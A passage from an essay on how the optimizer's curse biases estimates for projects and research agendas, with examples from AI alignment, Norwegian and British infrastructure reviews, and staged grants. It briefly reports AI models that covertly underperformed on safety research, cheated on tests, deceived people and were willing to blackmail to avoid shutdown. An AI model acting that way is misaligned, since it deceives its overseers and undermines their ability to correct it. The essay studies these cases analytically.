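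In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) makes a similar division. He expects AI to become good at designing and running experiments as it improves at research generally. Deciding what to aim for and how to measure it is a separate kind of work, and often the hardest part of a project. Ability is also not enough if a model underperforms without anyone noticing. In *AI #194*, Mowshowitz (2026) reported in November that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra covertly underperforms on safety research tasks.

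### Work that went better than expected

Some alignment work has gone better than people feared. In early 2025, Leike wrote a memo inside Anthropic because he was nervous about new models that cheated on tests and deceived people. He now says the memo "didn't age well". Some models had been willing to blackmail people to avoid being shut down, but a modest amount of extra training data reduced such behaviour to almost zero in Anthropic's tests from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards. Leike calls those tests very imperfect, though the best available.

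Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026) gives other examples. In 2019, leading AI researchers debated whether anyone could ever get AI to understand human values. Language models then picked up much of that understanding from human writing. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research said that basic methods for supervising AI with other AI had worked better than he expected, despite less effort going into them than he had hoped. David Dalrymple, of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even with no further progress on alignment.

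Several of these good surprises came from work that few people had expected much from. DeepMind's experiment included ordinary probes only for comparison, but they did so well that the team recommended them for monitoring that takes little compute. Companies trained models on human writing to make them capable, and would have done so without an alignment agenda. The optimizer's curse predicts this pattern, because options with unimpressive estimates are underestimated on average. A handful of cases can't establish the pattern, but a funder who looks only at the favoured agendas will be too pessimistic about the field.

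Nearly all the good news concerns models whose behaviour people can still check, so it is evidence only that the easier part of the problem was easier than expected.

### Ten agendas and the lowest estimate

An artificial example shows how much correction an optimistic estimate might need. Suppose there are ten agendas, any of which would solve the whole problem. The effort they would actually require has a median of 10 years, and its natural logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.7, so about two-thirds of them would take between 5 and 20 years. Each team's estimate has an independent error with the same standard deviation, so about two-thirds of the estimates are within a factor of two of the truth.

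These inputs are assumptions. Nobody has measured any of them for alignment.

The estimates vary more than the true efforts, with a standard deviation of 0.99 on a logarithmic scale. The lowest of ten estimates is typically 1.54 standard deviations below the median of 10 years, which gives 2.2 years. True differences and errors contribute equally to the spread, so α is 0.5 and the corrected estimate is 4.7 years, halfway between 2.2 and 10 on the logarithmic scale. The true effort could easily be anywhere from 2.8 to 7.7 years.

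The correction depends heavily on how accurate the teams are, because larger errors lower the lowest estimate while increasing the time that agenda can be expected to take. If the teams' errors were half as large, the lowest estimate would typically be 3.0 years and the corrected figure 3.8 years. If the errors were twice as large, the figures would be 0.9 and 6.2 years.

If the median of 10 years comes from the same ten teams' estimates, it reflects any mistake that they all make. Suppose every team has overlooked a complication that doubles the work. Their estimates still centre on 10 years, but the true median is 20, and the agenda estimated at 2.2 years will typically take about 9.3. In alignment, such a complication might be a sharp left turn, or the need to supervise systems that nobody understands.

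### Whether alignment as a whole is easy

People often judge how hard alignment is from the agendas for solving it. If one credible team says it can solve the problem in about two years, they may be tempted to conclude that the problem is about two years' work. The table extends the example to other numbers of agendas, without the shared mistake. All figures are typical values in years.

| Number of agendas | Lowest estimate | True effort of the easiest agenda | True effort of the agenda with the lowest estimate |
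|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 4.3 | 5.5 | 6.6 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 4.7 |
| 30 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.9 |

With ten agendas, the lowest estimate is too low even for the easiest agenda. The chooser also can't tell which agenda is easiest, so the one they pick usually takes longer than the easiest would. Anyone who treats the lowest estimate as the difficulty of alignment will be too optimistic in every row except the first.

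But the problem does become easier as the number of agendas grows. With thirty, the easiest typically takes 2.4 years instead of 10. Learning that many different approaches exist is therefore a good reason to be more hopeful, though by less than the best-looking estimate suggests. Similarly, Soares expected each agenda to fail but wrote that about a hundred fairly uncorrelated ones might put the odds in humanity's favour. If each of a hundred had an independent 3% chance of success, at least one would succeed 95% of the time.

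The benefit depends on the agendas being independent. If all ten agendas faced the same obstacles, so that 80% of the variation in difficulty was common to them, the easiest would typically take 6.2 years instead of 3.4. If Soares's hundred agendas all relied on one assumption with a 20% chance of being true, the chance that at least one succeeded could not exceed 20%.

It also depends on each agenda being a complete route to the goal. If alignment needs all ten to succeed, and the teams work at the same time, the problem is solved only when the slowest team finishes, which would typically take 29 years. Real agendas fall somewhere between these extremes. Interpretability, for instance, may be one way to check an automated researcher rather than a separate route. Before treating the number of agendas as grounds for hope, a reviewer should ask which could replace each other and which are parts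 of one plan.

If one agenda fails and the rest are independent of it, the overall estimate of difficulty should change only slightly. Removing one of the ten agendas at random raises the typical effort of the easiest from 3.4 to 3.5 years. Google DeepMind's disappointment with sparse autoencoders is therefore only weak evidence that alignment is hard, unless the autoencoders failed for a reason that affects other methods too. Marks suggests that some of the failures count against interpretability more broadly, which would make them stronger evidence.

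### Leike and Hubinger

The main dispute of 2025 and 2026 is about how much the recent successes show. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025) agrees with his Anthropic colleague Leike that current models are fairly well aligned, but thinks researchers have so far met only the easy versions of the problems. In his terms, alignment might be about as hard as building a steam engine or as hard as the Apollo programme, and present evidence doesn't rule out the harder case.

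Hubinger supports this by revisiting three ways he had thought training could go catastrophically wrong. The table gives the odds he put on each in early 2024.

| Possible cause of misalignment | Odds of catastrophe, early 2024 | Hubinger's view in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model to predict text | 5–10% | Now 1–5% |
| Later training that brings out a harmful persona | 10–15% | Has happened, but only in forms that are easy to detect |
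| Training on long real-world tasks that reward gaining power | 20–25% | Still the most worrying, and barely tested |

He has become more optimistic about the danger he always considered least likely. The danger he considered most likely hasn't really been tested, because developers have done little of the training that would test it. Successes so far are therefore little evidence about that danger.

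Leike accepts that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode". He finds the results more hopeful because his agenda doesn't require anyone to align a superintelligence directly. People only have to trust an AI researcher of roughly human ability, and they can check its work because alignment research is their own field. If he is right, stopping at the easier problem is a sound strategy, since the AI researcher will work on the rest.

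Hubinger also supports automating alignment research, but doubts that people can leave the hard problems to AI. Making the AI researcher trustworthy might require solving some of them. Human researchers will probably still be doing much of the work when the hard problems arise, and a race between companies might leave little time. Leike himself reports that his team spent much of 2025 working on "fuzzy" tasks, whose answers are hard to score, and made little progress. He thinks there are ways around this, such as letting the AI try many ideas and repeating the most interesting experiments.

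A reader raised a difficulty with that in a comment on Leike's post. Human scientists correct each other partly because they make different mistakes, but copies of one model will tend to make the same ones. Repeating an experiment removes lucky results, but it doesn't correct a misjudgement that every copy shares about what the experiment means. This is the same kind of shared error as in the ten-agenda example, but within a single agenda.

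The evidence favours Leike on current models and Hubinger on how far those results extend. Chen and colleagues' experiment doesn't settle their disagreement, because it used faults people can already measure. A better test would be to give AI researchers a problem with a known answer, hide the answer from their supervisors, and see whether the supervisors can tell good work from bad.

Neither man is a neutral judge, since people tend to work on agendas they already believe in, as Van den Steen's model implies. People who are optimistic about alignment as a whole, though, may leave the field. According to Transformer, Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job in December 2025 because he thought current methods would be enough and saw "no point" in more speculative work. If others leave for the same reason, those who remain will be too hopeful about their own agendas and too worried about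 alignment as a whole.

### When the correction does not apply

Some researchers choose an agenda for reasons other than tractability. Soares thought the theoretical work he favoured would take about a century at its recent pace, but he supported it because it addressed what he saw as the central problem. He didn't choose the work because that estimate was low, so the optimizer's curse gives no reason to raise it. Supporters of such an agenda are more likely to have overestimated its importance than its tractability.

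Other estimates already include a correction. If a careful team in the ten-agenda example had corrected its estimate from 2.2 years to 4.7, correcting it again would give 6.8. When a claim is made in words, such as "in sight", even the team may not know whether it includes a correction.

The correction for choosing the best-looking option is also small when most of the error is shared across estimates, as it was for the road schemes. Alignment researchers read the same papers, experiment on similar models and often work for the same few companies, so they probably share much of their error. Comparing agendas may then identify the best one fairly well, but everyone may still be badly wrong about how long it will take.

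## Choosing, funding and stopping so that the bias does less harm

A funder can't remove the errors from its estimates, but it can organise its decisions so that the errors do less damage. Some precautions help only before it approves a project and others only afterwards.

### Records and fresh estimates

The easiest precaution is to keep a list of every option the funder considered, including those it dropped early. For each option, the list should give the estimate, who made it, what allowances it already contains and why the funder kept or dropped the option. The list shows how many options the winner beat, and years later the funder can use it to check whether its estimates were calibrated.

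The next precaution is to pay someone with no stake in the outcome to re-estimate all the finalists. Re-estimating only the leader can make the choice worse. Suppose a ministry is choosing between two rail lines with equal benefits. The first would actually cost $950 million and the second $1,000 million, but their promoters estimate $840 million and $900 million. If the ministry got an accurate new estimate for the first line alone, that line would look $50 million more expensive than the second, and the ministry would switch to the line that costs more. With accurate new estimates for both, it would keep the first.

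Choosing by the new estimates brings back some of the curse, because the reviewers make errors too, so the budget still needs an allowance.

### Norway's outside reviewers

Norway has required outside reviews of most large state projects since 2000. The rule first covered projects estimated at 500 million kroner (about €60 million) or more, and the government raised the threshold to 750 million in 2011. The Ministry of Finance chooses the reviewers by competition and excludes any consultants who have already worked on the project. The reviewers examine the responsible agency's documents and make their own estimate of the range of possible costs, with probabilities.

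Parliament then sets a budget slightly below the amount the project has an 85% chance of staying within. The agency has to aim for a lower target, which it has a 50% chance of meeting, and needs the ministry's consent to exceed it. Managers therefore can't spend the reserve just because it is available.

*The Impact of External Quality Assurance of Costs Estimates on Cost Overruns* (Odeck, Welde and Volden, 2015) compares large road projects estimated before the reviews began with those estimated after, measuring final costs against the 85% figure.

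| | Estimated 1993–1999 | Estimated from 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of projects | 18 | 22 |
| Average difference from estimate | +13% | −11% |
| Share of projects over the estimate | 72% | 27% |
| Standard deviation (percentage points) | 21.5 | 17.2 |

The change in the average is too large to be due to chance. For comparison, road projects under 50 million kroner, which had no outside review, overran by about 11% in both periods. But large projects below the review threshold also seem to have improved. Odeck and colleagues think the reviews led the road authority to estimate all its larger projects more carefully. Another reform could have had the same effect. The authority had started using probability-based estimates in the mid-1990s, according to Klakegg's *State of Norwegian Projects* (2025).

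Odeck and colleagues also conclude that the authority now inflates its estimates to avoid overruns, but their evidence doesn't support this. The authority's estimates were 11% too high on average, while the consultants' were only 3% too high. But projects should exceed an 85% figure only about 15% of the time, so good estimates of this kind will be too high on average. Six of the 22 projects exceeded theirs, when about three would be expected, which if anything suggests that the estimates were still too low.

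Later results cover more kinds of project. *Avoiding Cost Overrun Through Stochastic Cost Estimation and External Quality Assurance* (Welde and Klakegg, 2022) found that only about a quarter of 96 reviewed government projects went over budget. In Klakegg's figures for 94 projects, final costs averaged 4.4% above the 50% target and 4.8% below the budget. 41% of projects met the target and 74% stayed within budget, so the estimates were slightly optimistic but far better than most in Flyvbjerg's samples. Deadlines were harder to meet. *Cost and schedule performance in large government projects* (2024) reports that 111 Norwegian projects finished ten months late on average, and only about a third met both their budget and their deadline.

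The reviews have done less to improve the choice of projects. The consultants check the budget just before Parliament votes, when the agency has usually settled on one design. *Governance regimes for large transport infrastructure investment projects*, a comparison of Norway and Sweden, cites evidence that Norwegian costs rise substantially before that vote. It also cites an evaluation of 20 completed projects, which did well on cost and schedule but scored lowest on benefits relative to costs. In 2005 Norway added an earlier review, which can change which project is chosen because it takes place while the agency is still comparing ways to meet a need.

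### Reference classes in Britain

In 2003, Britain's Treasury began requiring large projects to adjust their estimates using the record of similar past projects. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) examined 39 large British transport projects approved after that date. Their costs exceeded the adjusted estimates by 5% on average. An earlier study for the Treasury had found an average overrun of 38% across 50 large public projects.

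The fall from 38% to 5% is weak evidence by itself, because the earlier 50 projects were not all in transport. The government had discarded the records needed for a closer match, so Park also compared the British projects with 68 American ones that did not use reference classes.

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Intended share of projects within budget | 50% | 70% |
| Actual share within budget | 62% | 53% |
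| Average overrun | 5.3% | 7.7% |
| Average overrun if both had aimed for 70% | −4.7% | 7.7% |
| Standard deviation (percentage points, original estimates) | 39.7 | 27.2 |

The British budgets were more realistic on average, but the costs of individual projects varied more around them. One project cost 176% more than its estimate. Such variation is expected from a method that raises estimates by a typical overrun without finding out which projects overrun most. Park's data leave out cancelled projects and any rise in cost before the design was complete, so they can't show whether Britain chose better projects.

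Flyvbjerg had doubted that reference classes would help much where promoters understated costs on purpose. Kahneman told Park that reference classes should help if an independent agency made the adjustment, because the agency would work from past results instead of the promoter's account. The British averages fit Kahneman's view, though nobody knows how much of the earlier overrun was deliberate.

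### Making promoters pay for overruns

A promoter has less reason to understate a cost if it must pay part of the overrun. In the earlier example of two rail lines, the southern line would cost $1,200 million, and its promoter had to estimate less than $900 million to win. Suppose the promoter is a city and winning is worth $200 million to it. If the city must pay a quarter of any overrun, an estimate just under $900 million will cost it about $75 million, and it still comes out ahead. It would lose money by underestimating only if it had to pay more than two thirds of the overrun.

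A share that large causes other problems. An honest city whose estimate happened to be too low would also have to pay, so cautious promoters will pad their figures or not apply. Sincerely optimistic promoters won't be deterred, because they don't expect an overrun. And if the city can't pay, the government may rescue the project anyway, and promoters will anticipate this.

The evidence that having money at stake helps is limited and mixed. In the earlier Treasury study, costs exceeded estimates by 1% on privately financed projects, of which there were only 11, and by 47% on conventional ones. In Park's later sample, eight privately financed projects overran by 9%, compared with 4% for conventional ones.

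Flyvbjerg suggested in 2009 that some forecasts are so misleading that people should consider suing the forecasters, and perhaps jailing a few. A court would need evidence of intent, because the optimizer's curse makes forecasts for approved projects too favourable even when every forecaster is honest. For the same reason, a funder deciding which forecasters to trust should look at all their forecasts, including those for rejected projects that outsiders later re-estimated.

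### How a wrong choice becomes permanent

Suppose the ministry has picked the southern line and then learns that it will cost $1,200 million, while the northern line would cost $1,000 million. If it has spent $50 million, finishing the southern line will cost another $1,150 million, so switching saves $150 million. If it has spent $250 million, finishing the southern line will cost another $950 million, so the ministry should finish it, even though it was the wrong line to choose. The money already spent matters only because it reduces the remaining cost.

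Lock-in does the most harm when a funder carries on even though switching would still save money. Decision gates are meant to prevent this by requiring fresh approval, based on the latest estimates, while the funder can still choose something else. Eliasson argues that this requires planning more projects than the budget can pay for and letting them compete until the final decision.

Sweden has three such gates but cancels few projects at any of them. Eliasson gives several reasons:

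- Voters resent losing a promised project more than they welcome an unnamed alternative.
- Towns and companies plan housing and factories around a road or railway long before anyone builds it.
- Planning is slow and expensive, so people become reluctant to abandon a project after years of work.
- Officials often put weak projects on an indefinite waiting list, which avoids an unpleasant decision but leaves the project alive.

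Politicians can also bypass the gates. *Governance regimes for large transport infrastructure investment projects* describes how Swedish regional politicians make deals with national ones to get a favoured project into the plan. Norway has similar loopholes. Its cities negotiate packages of roads, railways and cycle paths with the national government, including one for the Oslo area worth about 100 billion kroner. Each project in a package still has to pass the outside review, but rejecting one could upset the whole agreement.

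Eliasson's remedies mostly make it easier to defend cancelling a project. The government should say repeatedly that a place in the plan is not a promise to build, and publish the standard that a project has to meet. If a project's cost rises, officials should name the other project that will lose its place. They should also publish a list of projects just outside the plan, so that people can see which project would benefit from each cancellation.

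A reserve list can bring the optimizer's curse back. By the time the ministry considers cancelling a project, planners have found most of its hidden costs, while the reserve projects may still have their first, optimistic estimates. In Sweden, cost estimates rose by almost 60% on average during planning. At that rate, we should expect a reserve project first estimated at $900 million to cost about $1,440 million, so replacing a well-studied $1,200 million project with it would probably be a mistake. The ministry should either bring the reserve project to the same stage of planning or correct its estimate before comparing the two.

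### A stopping rule set in advance

Research funders can make part of a grant conditional on early results. Suppose a team asks for $5 million to develop a way of detecting deception by AI models. Success would be worth $20 million to the funder, and failure would be worth nothing. The team puts its chance of success at 50%, but the funder shrinks this to 20% after considering how similar proposals have fared. The full grant then has an expected value of 0.2 × $20 million − $5 million, or −$1 million, so the funder should refuse it.

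The funder could instead offer $1 million for a one-year trial and the other $4 million only if the team passes a test. Before the work starts, the two sides write down the rule:

- **Milestone:** within a year, the method must pick out at least eight of ten models in which an outside group has planted deceptive behaviour, with no more than one false alarm among ten clean models.
- **Judge:** the outside group runs the test once, on models the team has never seen.
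- **Threshold:** the funder continues only if the chance of success is above 20%, since the remaining $4 million is a fifth of the $20 million prize.
- **Failure:** the grant ends, and the money goes to the next agenda on the funder's list.

Suppose a sound method would pass this test 80% of the time and an unsound one 20% of the time. The team then has a 32% chance of passing. If the team passes, the chance of success rises to 50%, and continuing is worth 0.5 × 20 − 4, or $6 million. If it fails, the chance falls to 6%, and the funder stops. The trial is worth 0.32 × 6 − 1, or about $0.9 million, even though the full grant was not worth making.

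The funder gets this gain only if it is willing to stop. If it would pay the other $4 million whatever the result, it is making the full grant in two instalments, which loses $1 million on average.

The team will probably see a failed test differently. It starts from its own estimate of 50%, so a failure lowers its estimated chance of success only to 20%, exactly the break-even point. Team members can accept the result in good faith and still see no clear reason to stop. The funder should therefore set the threshold beforehand, using its own corrected estimate.

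Relaxing the milestone can also make the trial worthless. If the funder accepts weaker evidence, so that an unsound method passes 60% of the time, a pass raises the chance of success to only 25%, and the trial loses about $0.4 million on average. Letting the team try several tests and report the best one weakens the milestone in a similar way, because one of them may go well by luck.

### Many trials or a few full grants

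Suppose the funder has about $25 million and many proposals like this one, each with an independent 20% chance of success. It could give five teams full grants, or start eleven trials and continue those that pass.

| | Five full grants | Eleven trials |
|---|---|---|
| Teams funded to the end, on average | 5 | 3.5 |
| Successes, on average | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Chance of at least one success | 67% | 85% |

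Trials do better here, even though they reject one sound method in five. This advantage depends on the test being informative: if the test were no better than a coin toss, the same money would produce only about 0.8 successes through trials, fewer than through full grants. The funder also needs some flexibility in its budget, because more teams will pass in some years than in others.

*Fostering breakthrough technologies* (Vilkkumaa et al., 2015) studies this choice with a more general model and finds that the best policy depends on what the funder wants. A funder that wants as many exceptional projects as possible should start many and abandon a high proportion of them. A funder that wants the highest average value should start fewer projects and fund them for longer. The two goals conflict most when evaluations are very uncertain at first but become accurate soon after work begins.

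The goals didn't conflict in the example of the eleven trials because only a success was worth anything. In the 2015 model, ordinary projects are valuable too, so abandoning them wastes useful work, and evaluating them costs money. A funder who wants a solution to one hard problem is in a situation closer to the example. Funders have more reason to make full grants if they also value training researchers and publishing modest results.

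Parkkali (2024) reviews evidence from practice in *Risk-informed project selection for developing breakthrough technologies*. A study of 1,500 German companies found that starting a broad range of projects was especially useful when uncertainty was high and the company could drop some later. A study of the US energy research agency ARPA-E found that being able to shorten, extend or end projects was valuable, particularly when projects were doing badly. But Parkkali also cites research suggesting that very short or insecure funding makes researchers choose safer topics. Trial funding therefore has to last long enough for a difficult idea to show some result.

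A funder can therefore shrink an agenda's estimate without rejecting the agenda. The funder would miss some worthwhile trials by rejecting every uncertain agenda, but would pay for too many full grants by accepting the teams' own figures.

### Agendas that share an assumption

The table of grants and trials assumed that the teams succeed or fail independently. Suppose instead that five agendas all rely on the same assumption, for example that people can reliably read an AI model's reasoning. The assumption has a 40% chance of being true. If it is true, each agenda has a 50% chance of success, and if it is false, they all fail. Each agenda still has a 20% chance overall.

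| Agendas funded | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| Five independent | 67% |
| Ten independent | 89% |
| Five that share the assumption | 39% |
| Ten that share the assumption | 40% |
| Four that share it and one independent | 50% |
| Four that share it and one independent with only a 10% chance | 44% |

Doubling the number of agendas that share the assumption raises the chance of at least one success by about one percentage point. Replacing one of the original five with an independent agenda raises it by 11 points, or by 5 if the independent agenda is half as likely to succeed. A funder who wants at least one success should therefore sometimes choose an independent agenda that looks less likely to succeed.

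A funder will miss this if it scores proposals separately and funds them from the top until the money runs out. All five portfolios of 20% agendas would look equally good when judged grant by grant. According to Parkkali, most public research funders score proposals one by one and have little influence on projects after making the grant. Asking applicants what would make their whole approach fail would reveal many shared assumptions. If a cheap experiment could test one of them, the funder should run it before paying for several agendas that depend on it.

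### Spreading bets on alignment

Anthropic took a portfolio approach to alignment in a research plan it published in March 2023. It said it didn't know how hard the problem would be and described three possibilities. In the optimistic case, existing methods would mostly be enough. In the intermediate case, alignment would be achievable but would take a lot of new science. In the pessimistic case, alignment might be impossible in practice, and the most useful work would be to collect evidence of this and warn others.

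This diversifies better than funding several methods that all assume the intermediate case. Work that demonstrates a safety method's failure can be valuable precisely when the agendas for improving that method fail. But describing three cases spreads the risk only if the company gives each enough staff and computing power, and keeps doing so when the optimistic case produces the most encouraging results, since those results provide little evidence about the pessimistic case.

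Google DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders is an example of a useful review, because the team compared its method with a simpler alternative and was willing to change its plans. Marks's objection to the test shows why supporters of an agenda should agree beforehand which results would count against it.

A stopping rule must also commit the funder to providing the resources the team needs. If a team struggles to get computing power, as Leike said OpenAI's Superalignment team did, a missed milestone is weak evidence about the quality of its research.

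Reviewers without a stake are hard to find in such a small field. Most people who understand an alignment agenda work on it, on a rival to it, or for a company that has invested in one of them. A funder can reduce the problem by asking researchers to rate every agenda except their own. It could also include reviewers from neighbouring fields such as computer security, who are less likely to share the assumptions common in alignment research.

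### Do low estimates get good work started?

In 1967 the economist Albert Hirschman questioned the assumption behind all these precautions, that more realistic estimates lead to better decisions. After studying eleven development projects, he argued that planners underestimate both the difficulties ahead and their own ability to overcome them. A realistic estimate of the difficulties would have put them off. Without one, they started, and ended up with solutions and benefits they could not have foreseen. Hirschman called this mechanism the Hiding Hand.

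Suppose a project will cost $150 million and bring benefits of $200 million, but planners expect a cost of $100 million and benefits of $120 million. They build it, and it yields a net benefit of $50 million. If they had known the true cost but not the true benefits, they would have rejected it. The low cost estimate helped only because the benefit estimate was also too low. If they had known the true benefits, they would have built the project at either cost.

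Hirschman's defence therefore works as a general rule only if unexpected benefits usually make up for unexpected costs. Flyvbjerg (2016), in *The Fallacy of Beneficial Ignorance*, tested this on a much larger set of projects and concluded that ignorance is bad for planning, because it leads people to start projects they should have left alone. He also criticised Hirschman's sample as too small to support his broad claims. Flyvbjerg and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call the more common pattern, in which planners foresee neither the high costs nor the disappointing benefits, the Malevolent Hiding Hand. The averages in the 2021 sample described earlier fit this pattern, since all eight types of project cost more and brought fewer benefits than forecast.

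Lavagnon Ika, one of Flyvbjerg's critics in the dispute over cost overruns, replied in 2018 that Flyvbjerg had tested a straw man. The test may have been too narrow. The benefit figures in the 2021 sample mostly measure first-year use, but Hirschman was interested in what people learned and invented while solving problems, and those benefits may take decades to appear. The optimizer's curse would also tend to pull average benefits below forecasts, even if the Hiding Hand had rescued some of the projects.

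Despite these objections, Hirschman's mechanism may work in particular cases, but that doesn't make low estimates a good policy. Someone who relies on the Hiding Hand can't know beforehand which projects will have hidden benefits, and low estimates help bad projects win approval as well as good ones. If a funder fears that realistic estimates will put people off difficult but valuable research, it can pay for a trial. The trial gives researchers a chance to discover unexpected solutions, and it can start without anyone believing a false estimate.
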